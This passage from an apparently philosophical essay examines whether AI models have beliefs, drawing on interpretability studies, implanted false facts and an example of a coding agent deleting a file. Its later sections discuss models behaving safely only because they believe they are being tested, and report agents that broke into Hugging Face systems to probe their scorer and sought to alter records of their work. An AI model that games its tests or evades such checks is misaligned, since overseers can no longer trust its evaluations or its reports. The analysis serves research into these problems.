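The hardware isn't a good candidate either. One computer may handle many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas. It seems more natural to attribute the belief to the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers instead identifies the quasi-agent with the whole thread of the conversation, including any such switches.

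Beckmann and Butlin think switching models brings in a new mind. The new model can't use the old one's activations, so it has to compute its own by processing the text again from the beginning. Suppose this happened after the coding agent's search but before the delete command. On Chalmers's view, one believer searched for the file and then deleted it. On Beckmann and Butlin's, the second model acted on a belief it had formed itself from the same text. The commands and messages might be identical either way, so we can't tell from them which view is right.

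Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates because he thinks the steps by which a model produces successive tokens have too little in common to belong to one lasting mind. According to him, they share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward much information from its earlier activations, more than the transcript could preserve. They are right about how these models work, but whether this is enough for there to be a lasting believer depends on what the activations represent.

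They also introduce two views on which the believer is a persona, a stable character with its own values and typical behaviour. Chalmers reports that people write to him about a conscious being they say they have found in a chatbot, and he calls this recurring character Aura. Suppose a conversation starts with the ordinary assistant and gradually shifts to Aura. If the believer is the virtual instance, one mind has changed its opinions. On their instance-persona view, Aura is a new mind that begins partway through. On the model-persona view, the same Aura appears in every conversation where the model takes on that character.

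The persona views make better predictions when a character changes, which matters to an interpretationist. But they oddly imply that if the coding agent turned into Aura after its search, Aura would immediately have access to everything the assistant had found, and would presumably "believe" that nothing used rates.csv. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a drawback, and they don't choose between the three views. They also distinguish personas from shallower roles, such as Darwin, that a model can play without much internal change. The evidence that models have a few distinct personas, rather than a smooth range of characters, is still limited.

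### Branching a conversation

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this dispute. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. Each model then continued from five copies of each piece of reasoning by stating a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. If only the trained model had beliefs, answers about the same case should differ no more when they follow different pieces of reasoning than when they follow the same one. If each piece of reasoning led to its own belief, answers that follow the same piece should cluster together.

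The answers did cluster. Typically, about half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they followed. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder used outputs from one line of reasoning to predict outputs from another about the same case. These predictions were usually better than chance, but generally worse, sometimes much worse, than predictions based on outputs from the same line of reasoning. So we can learn something about what the agent in one conversation believes by questioning the same model in another, but we could learn more from the first conversation itself.

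It is less clear that the clusters reveal *beliefs* of the separate conversations. Reasoning that focuses on a patient's diabetes would probably lead any careful reader to give a higher probability. To check this, researchers could give the same reasoning to a different model. If that model's answers clustered just as strongly and around the same values, the clusters would be better evidence about the text than about anything particular to the model that wrote it.

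The result also affects how we read Anthropic's second investigation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that most of the tool outputs came from real systems, but the agent in the incident rarely concluded this. If beliefs belong to the trained model, the model seems to have known the truth and failed to use it. If they belong to single conversations, the fresh copies were different believers, and their answers show what the agent could have concluded from the evidence, not what it believed.

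## Can a belief be found inside a model and shown to produce an output?

A representationalist who says that the coding agent deleted rates.csv because it believed nothing used the file is claiming that one of the agent's internal states represented the file as unused, functioned as a belief, and led to the delete command in the normal way. An engineer can test this more directly than anyone can test the same claim about a person, because she can record every activation and alter any of them, but she first has to decide what would count as finding a belief.

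### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation inside a language model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but recommend looking for them in language models because the models' behaviour is limited and their activations are fully open to inspection. The first reason is weaker for agents that run commands, since their behaviour is less limited than that of the chatbots of 2024. But their activations are still open to inspection, and behaviour alone can't distinguish a confident agent from a reckless one.

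Accuracy requires that what researchers read off the representation is mostly true, at least for claims the model should know. Beliefs can be false, but researchers need some cases where they can be confident of what the model believes before they apply their method to cases where it may be mistaken. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because a probe can achieve it by detecting something other than truth. This happened with probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023, which separated true statements from false ones very well. Their statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

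Coherence requires consistent results for claims that are logically related or mean the same thing. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, for instance, but a model shouldn't represent both claims as true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to search for a model's beliefs, but their method was also fragile when sentences contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs, because too many sets of claims are coherent. For example, the claims true in some imaginary world are as consistent with one another as the claims true in ours.

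Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects, so that a method developed on statements about cities also works on statements about job applicants. Some evidence suggests that models fail this condition. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true from false statements could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. Uniformity seems less important for explaining a single output. If the coding agent reliably represented files as unused, an engineer could cite that representation without knowing how the agent represents facts about other subjects.

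To meet the use condition, a model must rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for the rain over a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should give worse advice, such as recommending the newspaper. A model can contain information without using it in this way. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) could partly read the state of a game board from the activations of an untrained network, though 93% of that network's moves were illegal.

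Testing whether a model uses a belief to produce an output is harder than testing whether it uses grammatical information, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. For example, a liar and an honest person both need true beliefs to decide what to say, but the same belief can lead them to say different things.

### What a log of beliefs would record

Suppose researchers find that the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a model. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To find a belief, researchers therefore need to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude to it. A system that represents the proposition that a war has broken out might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers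 calls the attempt to identify such attitudes propositional interpretability.

His main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system, which would take full information about an AI system's computations and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. His sample log is for a chess player that wants to win, judges with 80% confidence that a queen move will do it, and makes the move. A log for the coding agent might contain these entries:

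- Goal: tidy up the project.
- Judgment (90% confident): nothing uses rates.csv.
- Judgment (99% confident): rates.csv puts the project over its size limit.
- Action: delete rates.csv.

This log would show whether the agent believed that nothing used the file, but not whether it deleted the file *because* it believed this, since the size limit could also explain the deletion. Chalmers suggests an extension called reason logging, which would add a link wherever an earlier attitude played a substantial role in forming a later one. An explanation that cites a belief needs such a link between the belief and the action.

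No existing method comes close to producing such a log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. One method finds the activations that matter most to a particular answer and edits the model there. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to make a model state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as a person with that belief would. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests the edit changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

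Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into millions of features, many of which seem to match concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but the method is much better at finding concepts than propositions. Some of the features may not be concepts the model is using. For example, a feature may be active when a model flatters a user even if the model isn't representing flattery, just as people can flatter others without thinking about flattery.

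Feng and colleagues (2024) have read whole propositions from a model's activations in simple settings. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third step matches each name to a country. The resulting proposition might be that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers prepared for, so an investigator couldn't use it to discover a belief that nobody had thought of.

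Chalmers allows a log to record "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. This lets engineers predict what AI systems will do without first settling whether those systems have minds. But an entry for a generalized attitude would show at most that the coding agent had a belief in the sense that a thermostat does.

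### Reading a state and changing it

To test whether a state affects an output, researchers usually train a probe to read the state, alter the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, and check whether the output changes as expected.

Real models have thousands of activations for each token, but suppose the coding agent had only two. A probe subtracts the second from the first and labels a positive result "unused" and a negative one "in use". After the empty search result, the activations are 3 and 1, so the probe gives 2, or "unused". The engineer changes them to 1 and 3, which gives −2, or "in use", and lets the agent continue. If the agent now leaves rates.csv alone, the activations she changed affect whether it deletes the file.

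If the agent deletes the file anyway, the probe may have found information that the agent doesn't use. A positive result can also mislead the engineer, because she may have changed more than one state. Activations of −1 and 1 also give −2, and so do 3 and 5. She can't tell from the probe which of these changes affects only what the agent represents about the file's use. If the first activation also helps to represent the file's size, lowering it may change both of the agent's reasons for deleting the file.

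### Othello-GPT

An early example of the full procedure comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture each other's discs by enclosing them. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Each move was only a label such as "A4", and the model received neither the rules nor any information about the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model's error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't simply memorised the games.

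The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on an untrained network. Next they altered the activations until the probe's reading of a single square changed, for example from white to black. If the model was using this state, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 tests, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors against those moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

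In another 1,000 tests, the intervention changed the board to a position that no legal game could produce. The model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. These tests are especially informative because the model can't have learned a separate response to each impossible board. It must have been working out legal moves from the states of the squares.

The model's later layers partly undid the alterations, so the researchers had to repeat them from layer to layer. Interventions on beliefs generally face this problem because the evidence for the original belief is still in the model's input. If an engineer changed the coding agent's state from "unused" to "in use", the agent could form the original belief again from the empty search result.

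Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes. Simple linear ones, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had been looking for the wrong thing. The model doesn't represent squares as black or white, but as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Once the researchers trained linear probes to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to as high as 99.6%. They could then change a square by adding a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the activations x:

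x′ = x + αv

Here v is the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. After switching the owner of a square this way, the model's predictions had 0.10 errors on average, as good a result as the more complicated method gave.

An engineer could make the same kind of mistake with rates.csv. If the agent represents files as "safe to change" or "risky to change", a probe for "unused" might do badly even though the agent has a state that guides how it treats the file. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no relevant belief.

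Nanda and colleagues also found that the representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had all 64 squares right. This became more common towards the end of the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and the model may use a shortcut. Changing the board representation still changed the model's moves in these late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the researchers suggest that the model uses several methods at the same time.

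This matters for explanations that cite beliefs, because a state that can change an output may not have produced it on a particular occasion. The interventionist test has the same difficulty when there are two reasons for the same action. Late in a game, the explanation "it played A4 because it represented the board this way" might be false even though changing the representation would have led to a different move.

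Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that probes can pick up accidental correlations, and tests seven kinds of language model with a method that avoids this problem. It reports more direct evidence that models learn the layout of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models use the board for anything except predicting moves. The researchers trained Othello models further on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs. If the models had relied on the board, they would have extended what they learned to other cases according to the state of the board. They did not, even though they had made legal moves nearly all the time.

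The two findings are compatible, because a model can represent the board and use that representation for only one purpose. But beliefs normally aren't tied to one purpose. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed can use that belief to plan a route, warn a friend or win a bet. Othello-GPT gives very good evidence of an internal state with content that affects outputs, and much weaker evidence that this state has the role of a belief.

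### Paris or New York?

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious claim that forming beliefs causally drives the choice of answers in two ordinary language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They are interested in this because belief-guided agency is on a list of possible indicators of consciousness in AI, though they don't claim that the models are conscious.

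In a typical test, the prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is. As the model reasons in writing before its final answer, the researchers measure how strongly its activations represent "Paris" and "New York". They take the activations from one layer at one position in the text and insert them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, they count Paris as present in those activations.

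An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of layer and position combinations in which it is present. The researchers leave out positions where neither answer appears in any layer. For example, if ten positions remained and they examined 20 layers at each, finding Paris in 120 of the 200 combinations and New York in 40, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.4 in favour of Paris.

The median difference changed with the prompt as expected. When the prompt contained only the question, the difference was 0.61 in Llama and 0.45 in Gemma, favouring the true answer. When the prompt asserted a false answer, the difference fell to 0.21 in Llama and −0.35 in Gemma, so the false answer became dominant in Gemma. The effect was much smaller when the prompt mentioned the false answer without asserting it. In Gemma, the difference was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an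 encyclopedia and −0.22 when it cited an anonymous Reddit post.

To test for causation, the researchers took activations that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added them to the model's activations at every tenth token of its reasoning. They then compared the scores from which the model calculates the probabilities of the two answers. The gap between the scores moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer being promoted. The researchers would expect 50% by chance.

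A test could count towards these success rates even if the model didn't change its answer. If Paris scored 5 points higher than New York before the intervention and 3 points higher after it, the test counts as a success, but the model would still most likely answer "Paris". The paper also describes no control in which the researchers add an unrelated vector of the same size. Any disturbance might lower a model's confidence in its original answer and so narrow the gap. The control would show how much of the effect depends on what the added activations represent.

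The most serious weakness is that a "belief" in this study is a representation of a concept, such as Paris, rather than of a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers's point about killing and humans applies here. A model writing "the user is wrong about New York" also represents New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reply, correctly, that averaging over the whole text reduces the influence of passing mentions. But repeatedly adding activations for "New York" could make those words more likely to appear without making the model represent New York as the capital of anything. It could also change the reasoning the model writes, which could then affect the answer.

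One of their results suggests that a model's answer can differ from the one whose representation is dominant. When the prompt told Llama to treat the user's claims as absolutely authoritative, the model gave false answers, but it represented the false answer more weakly and the true answer more strongly than under other prompts. The researchers suggest that instructions may make it easier for a model to adopt certain beliefs. Another explanation is that Llama was following an order to give an answer it didn't believe, in which case the order explains the output, rather than a belief about France.

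The researchers also tested whether models can report these internal scores. They gave each model 30 example questions with a label for low, medium or high dominance, and the model had to work out what the labels meant and apply them to new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. When the researchers added activations for the false answer to Gemma without changing the text of the question, it labelled that answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. So Gemma's reports seem to depend partly on its internal state and not only on the wording of the question, which is necessary for its stated reasons to be reports of its beliefs. But Llama did barely better than guessing on a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to.

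### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see how the model uses it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: telling the model the false fact in its prompt, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the true one, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the false fact was true.

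They define "belief depth" by how widely the model applies the fact, how well the fact survives challenges, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles its representations of things it really knows. To test how widely the model applied the baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

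Models trained on the documents generally used the false fact in all these tasks. They also kept to it when researchers told them they had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Editing the network worked badly, because it often changed one consequence of a fact and left others alone, as with the Eiffel Tower. Such an edited model is a real example of something like the patchwork agent, because what it says about a fact in one setting doesn't carry over to others.

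The success of the documents is some evidence against a patchwork, since a separate habit for each kind of document would be unlikely to help with writing code for an oven. It isn't conclusive, because the documents described many consequences of the false fact, and the researchers found that their variety was an important reason the method worked. Training also changes many of the network's weights at once, so the experiment shows that training led to the 450°F setting in the code but doesn't identify a single state that did.

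Models were less consistent in treating very implausible facts as true. A model that learned from the documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A dispositionalist can treat the model like Schwitzgebel's absent-minded driver and list the situations in which it acts as if the law were true. It is harder to decide whether the model gave a wrong answer "because it believed" the inverse cube law, since it could also identify the law as false.

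The internal evidence depends on the kind of probe. Slocum and colleagues first trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge. For most facts, these probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the false claim came from documents or from the prompt. They then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe to separate the false from the true. This probe identified most of the false facts, including ones it hadn't seen in training. It missed only the most plausible of those implanted through documents, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS.

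Slocum and colleagues say the model need not have secretly disbelieved the facts the second probe identified. The artificial documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. It may therefore have detected that a fact was unusual, not that the model regarded it as false. People, too, can believe a fact they find surprising.

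The ordinary probes classified the facts from the prompt as true, and the model used them in its work, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that it hadn't really believed them. That may be right, but a real belief can be easy to give up. The coding agent's belief about rates.csv would rest on one empty search result, and the agent should drop it as soon as someone mentions the nightly job. If a model holds on to 450°F whatever anyone tells it, Grace Helton's argument about revising beliefs even counts against calling this a belief. Depth seems a better measure of how firmly a model holds a claim than of whether it believes it.

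### "It behaved well because it believed it was being tested"

If a model behaves safely in a test because it believes it is being tested, it may not behave safely in real use. This belief is true, unlike the one cited to explain Claude's attacks during the hacking exercises. Both beliefs are about the model's own situation, and developers have a strong practical reason to find out whether they produced the behaviour.

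Developers could train a probe on transcripts from tests and from real use, then weaken the state it reads and run the safety test again. If the model now behaves badly, that doesn't prove that its belief about being tested had kept it in line. Tests may be shorter, tidier or more dramatic than real use, and the probe may have learned to detect one of these differences instead of a belief about testing. To reduce this risk, the developers could check the probe on realistic tests and on unusual requests from real users.

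The intervention could also weaken something besides the belief, such as the model's general caution. To check this, the developers could compare its effects with those of same-sized changes in unrelated directions. They could also give the altered model tasks where caution matters but testing doesn't, such as a request to run a risky command on its own test files. If it became careless there too, the belief about being tested would be a less convincing explanation of its earlier good behaviour.

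Even a clear result would leave open what the state represents. A model might represent "this is a test", "someone will read this" or "this story is made up", and any of these might make it behave better. Each would call for a different response. A model that behaves well because it believes someone will read its output should keep doing so under supervision in real use, whereas a model that behaves well only in tests would not.

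### Testing the explanation of the deletion

To test whether the coding agent deleted rates.csv because it believed that nothing used it, the engineer could use other projects, where she knows which files are in use, to train a probe that classifies files as used or unused. The probe's input would be the agent's activations after it had searched for each file. The probe should also work on projects outside its training data, and should give the same result for "nothing uses this file" and "this file is not in use". If it then classified rates.csv as unused in the original session, although the nightly job was using it, she would have evidence of a false representation. The probe couldn't be detecting whether the file was actually in use, because nothing in the agent's input mentioned the job.

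She could then restore the session to the moment after the search, change the state to "in use", and run the agent many times from that point. If one state guided everything the agent did with the file, as in the single-state agent, its message to the developer should change along with the delete command. She should also check that the agent still represented the file's size correctly, in case the change had altered that too.

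A further test could rule out the abnormal route, in which the state only makes the agent write "unused file" and the delete command follows those words out of habit. The engineer could change the state while keeping the words the same. If the agent still deleted the file every time, its decision would seem to depend on the words rather than on how it represented the file when it issued the command.

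In the Othello experiments, the researchers knew what the model should do if it was using the state they had changed, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves are legal on an altered board. The engineer would have no such rules for what a coding agent should do when it represents a file as in use. A careful agent would leave the file alone or ask the developer, but a reckless one might delete it anyway. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that the agent never had the belief, when in fact it had the belief and disregarded it.

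## What does someone who explains an AI output by its beliefs commit to?

An engineer would have to train a probe, alter activations and rerun the session many times to show that an internal state led the coding agent to delete rates.csv. Hardly anyone who says "it deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it" has done any of this, and many don't mean to claim that an internal state caused the deletion. A developer may just want a short way to describe the incident to a colleague, while an investigator who writes the same words in an incident report may want the company to supervise the agent differently.

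### Four claims in the same words

At the least, the speaker is using "it believed that nothing used the file" as shorthand for the search, the empty result and the message to the developer. The shorthand would be wrong if the log showed that the search had found the nightly job and that the agent had deleted the file anyway.

Usually the speaker also expects the agent's other outputs to fit the belief. If the developer asks whether anything uses rates.csv, the agent should say no, and it should leave alone files that its searches show are in use. Outputs that don't fit are evidence against this prediction claim, though a single slip doesn't refute it, since people are inconsistent too. The best models in Smolin and Wilder's study did well on a demanding test of this kind, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will be consistent in a particular session. Goldstein and Levinstein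 worry about how stable models' outputs are, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

An output can fit a belief without depending on it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Someone who claims that an agent deleted a file because it believed that nothing used the file needs evidence that the agent would have left it alone without that belief. The claim fails if the agent learns that a nightly job uses the file, says that the file is in use, plans its other work accordingly, and deletes the file anyway. We have to judge what the agent believes without counting the deletion as evidence, or the belief we attribute to it will always change with the deletion.

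A representationalist will normally mean, more specifically, that a state inside the agent represented the file as unused and led to the delete command. One failed search for such a state wouldn't refute this claim, because the engineer may have looked for the wrong representation. The claim would be in serious trouble if she found a state that passed her other tests, but changing it changed the agent's message and not the delete command. She would refute the claim if she traced the command to a mechanism that didn't represent the file as unused, as in the patchwork agent.

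| What the speaker claims | A wording that claims no more | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The description is convenient | "The agent deleted rates.csv as if nothing used it." | The log shows that the agent had found the nightly job before it deleted the file. |
| The description predicts other outputs | "The agent treated rates.csv as unused, and we expect its other outputs in the session to fit that." | The agent tells the developer that the file is in use, or also deletes files that its searches show to be in use. |
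| The output would have differed had the belief differed | "The agent would have kept rates.csv if it had not taken the file to be unused." | In reruns, the agent learns of the nightly job, says that the file is in use, and still deletes it. |
| An internal state with that content produced the output | "A state inside the agent represented rates.csv as unused and led to the delete command." | Changing the state changes the message but not the command, or the command comes from a mechanism that doesn't represent the file as unused. |

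Claims lower in the table need more evidence, but they don't always imply the claims above them. For example, an internal state may have produced the deletion even if, without that state, the agent would still have deleted the file to meet a size limit.

"It deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it" claims more than the first two wordings, since "because" implies more than that the belief fits the behaviour, and listeners may expect more too. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigates the hypothesis that people prefer to attribute beliefs that are good explanations of the behaviour they observe. The three factors it considers are accuracy, informativity and causality. If the hypothesis is right, people who hear about a belief will tend to assume that it helped cause the action, so a speaker who only wants a shorthand should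 choose other words.

### Why speakers add "it thought"

Psychologists have studied when people mention a belief in an explanation and when they leave it out. A woman who turned on a sprinkler will probably say she did it "because the plants were dry", while an onlooker may say "she thought the plants were dry". In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson treat these as two ways of expressing the same hypothesis about why she acted.

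In the first of six studies, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain something they had done, and the last time they had tried to explain something someone else had done. When they explained their own actions by beliefs, they gave on average 1.20 belief reasons without a verb such as "thought" and 0.24 with one. For other people's actions, the averages were 0.33 and 0.78. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the actions or took the explanations from recorded conversations. Over nine studies, the average effect was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62).

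Malle and colleagues give two reasons for this. Someone who turns on a sprinkler is normally thinking about the plants, not about her own beliefs. An onlooker can also use "she thought" to avoid endorsing her belief, as Collins observed. Physical distance also seems to matter. Onlookers who had been present left out "thought" about as often as the people who had acted, though the comparison included only 14 distant onlookers.

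In the sixth study, the researchers asked some onlookers to make the person they were describing look good. These onlookers used "thought" and similar verbs more than twice as often as other onlookers did (an average of 0.86 versus 0.39). The study was small, with 29 pairs of actors and onlookers, but the researchers suggest that mentioning a belief can help justify an action. So when a developer writes that its model attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, the mention of belief may also make the model look better. The explanation may still be true, but readers have an extra reason to ask for evidence.

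These studies were about people. With software, leaving out "thought" can change the hypothesis. Malle and colleagues point out that "Anne invited Ben for dinner because he had helped her paint her room" can give Anne's reason only if she knew he had helped. Listeners therefore assume she knew. They can't assume this about a script like the one that deleted every file marked as stale.

Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* cites a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle as evidence that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain robots' behaviour as they use for people's. These include choosing between beliefs and desires, and choosing whether to introduce a belief with "thought".

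In one survey, 155 people watched a video in which a human tried to deceive a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. When explaining what the robot did, 19% cited the robot's belief that the human was deceiving it, although robots arguably don't reason about other minds. In a negotiation task, those participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot. The survey can't establish that the attribution caused this, but it suggests that such attributions can be more than a figure of speech.

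### "As if"

People can explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs without thinking that those beliefs exist. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that on Dennett's account, taking the intentional stance towards a robot doesn't imply thinking that its beliefs exist. Datteri adds that few studies of human–robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think such beliefs exist.

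A cautious speaker can say that the agent acted *as if* it believed that nothing used rates.csv. This avoids any commitment to an internal belief, but it also no longer explains the action. Water runs downhill as if it wanted to reach the sea, and someone who thinks of it this way can predict roughly where it will go, but gravity explains its path. If water really wanted to reach the sea, it would climb over a low bank that blocked the way to a steeper slope, but it collects behind the bank.

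In the same way, "it acted as if nothing used the file" helps the developer predict what the agent will do next, but doesn't explain why it deleted the file. The prediction may also fail in situations where nobody has watched the agent. To explain the deletion, the speaker has to say what made the agent act this way. "An empty search result leads this agent to treat a file as unused" does this without using the word "belief". This is a causal claim, so the speaker needs evidence from reruns with a different search result.

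### Make-believe

One could also treat the belief as part of a story. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands our interactions with chatbots as make-believe, and connects the study of chatbots with how we learn from scientific instruments. Make-believe can convey facts. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the example of telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns where Crotone is without thinking that Italy is a boot.

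On this approach, "the agent believed that nothing used rates.csv" is true only in the story, but it can still be informative about the agent's real outputs. Whether it explains the deletion depends on what it stands for. "Crotone has a harbour because it is on the edge of the boot" is a good explanation because we can replace "the boot" with a description of Italy's coast. Someone who explains a real deletion by a make-believe belief must be able to replace the belief in a similar way, for example with a description of how the agent responds to search results. Otherwise the belief explains the deletion only within the story. Explaining the deletion by the beliefs of a character the model plays has the same problem.

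### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" is more precise than "as if" and doesn't require a story. Someone who says the coding agent quasi-believed that nothing used rates.csv makes the prediction claim without saying whether the agent really believed it. They are wrong if some other interpretation better fits the agent's behaviour as a whole.

The explanation "It deleted the file because it quasi-believed that nothing used it" is partly circular if the deletion is among the evidence for the quasi-belief. It is stronger if there is other evidence. Suppose the agent had already told the developer that nothing used the file and had dropped it from a list of files to back up. The quasi-belief would then explain the deletion in a modest sense, by making it unsurprising. But a falling barometer makes a storm unsurprising without causing it, so the speaker still hasn't shown that the quasi-belief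 affected what the agent did.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that terms like "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" apply too widely. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that often turned its users' statements into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. The difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like a matter of degree to Congdon, who says we will eventually have to determine whether models have quasi-beliefs or actual ones.

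Chalmers could reply that ELIZA isn't easy to interpret as wanting to know more about anyone, because it made so little use of the answers. That is true, but it again makes the difference one of degree. Whether quasi-beliefs are enough depends on what we want to know. A developer deciding whether to let the agent delete files unsupervised may need only its quasi-beliefs, but an engineer repairing it needs to know more, because the single-state agent and the patchwork agent have the same quasi-beliefs.

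### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt and two METR staff members investigated. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marked the tasks, rather than by stealing answers. They also wrote that the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own work "because they (incorrectly) believed" that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

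The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared with one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought. Much of their evidence therefore consists of reasons that the agents stated. But some of what the agents did supports the same explanation:

- Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, so they had little to gain from stealing answers.
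- Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, in case the scorer disqualified them for having seen it.
- Others risked failing their own tasks to help the group find out how the scorer worked.

This behaviour makes sense if the agents expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, but it would be puzzling if they had only wanted the answers themselves.

The agents' apparent lack of interest in altering their chains of thought fits this explanation less well, because a scorer with access to the full record would have seen those too. The investigators aren't sure why the agents seemed to think the scorer wouldn't look there. One possibility they suggest is that training had left the agents with a tendency not to worry about it. An interpreter can always save an explanation by adding another belief, in this case that the scorer ignores chains of thought, but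 if they do this whenever a prediction fails, the explanation will soon predict nothing.

The evidence supports the prediction claim fairly well, with one reservation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. The investigators found that the model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading, so they worry that its summaries were too charitable.

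The evidence doesn't establish that the agents would have acted differently without the belief. To test this, researchers could repeat the exercise and tell some agents, truthfully, that nobody would check how they had obtained their answers. The agents might take this as permission to cheat, so the test would also need a group that received permission but no information about the scorer. The investigators couldn't run such a test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to OpenAI's own researchers. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained about this lack of access and doubted that the investigators could do any ablation experiments, which remove one factor to see what changes. Messages and transcripts also can't show that an internal state represented the scorer as checking the agents' methods.

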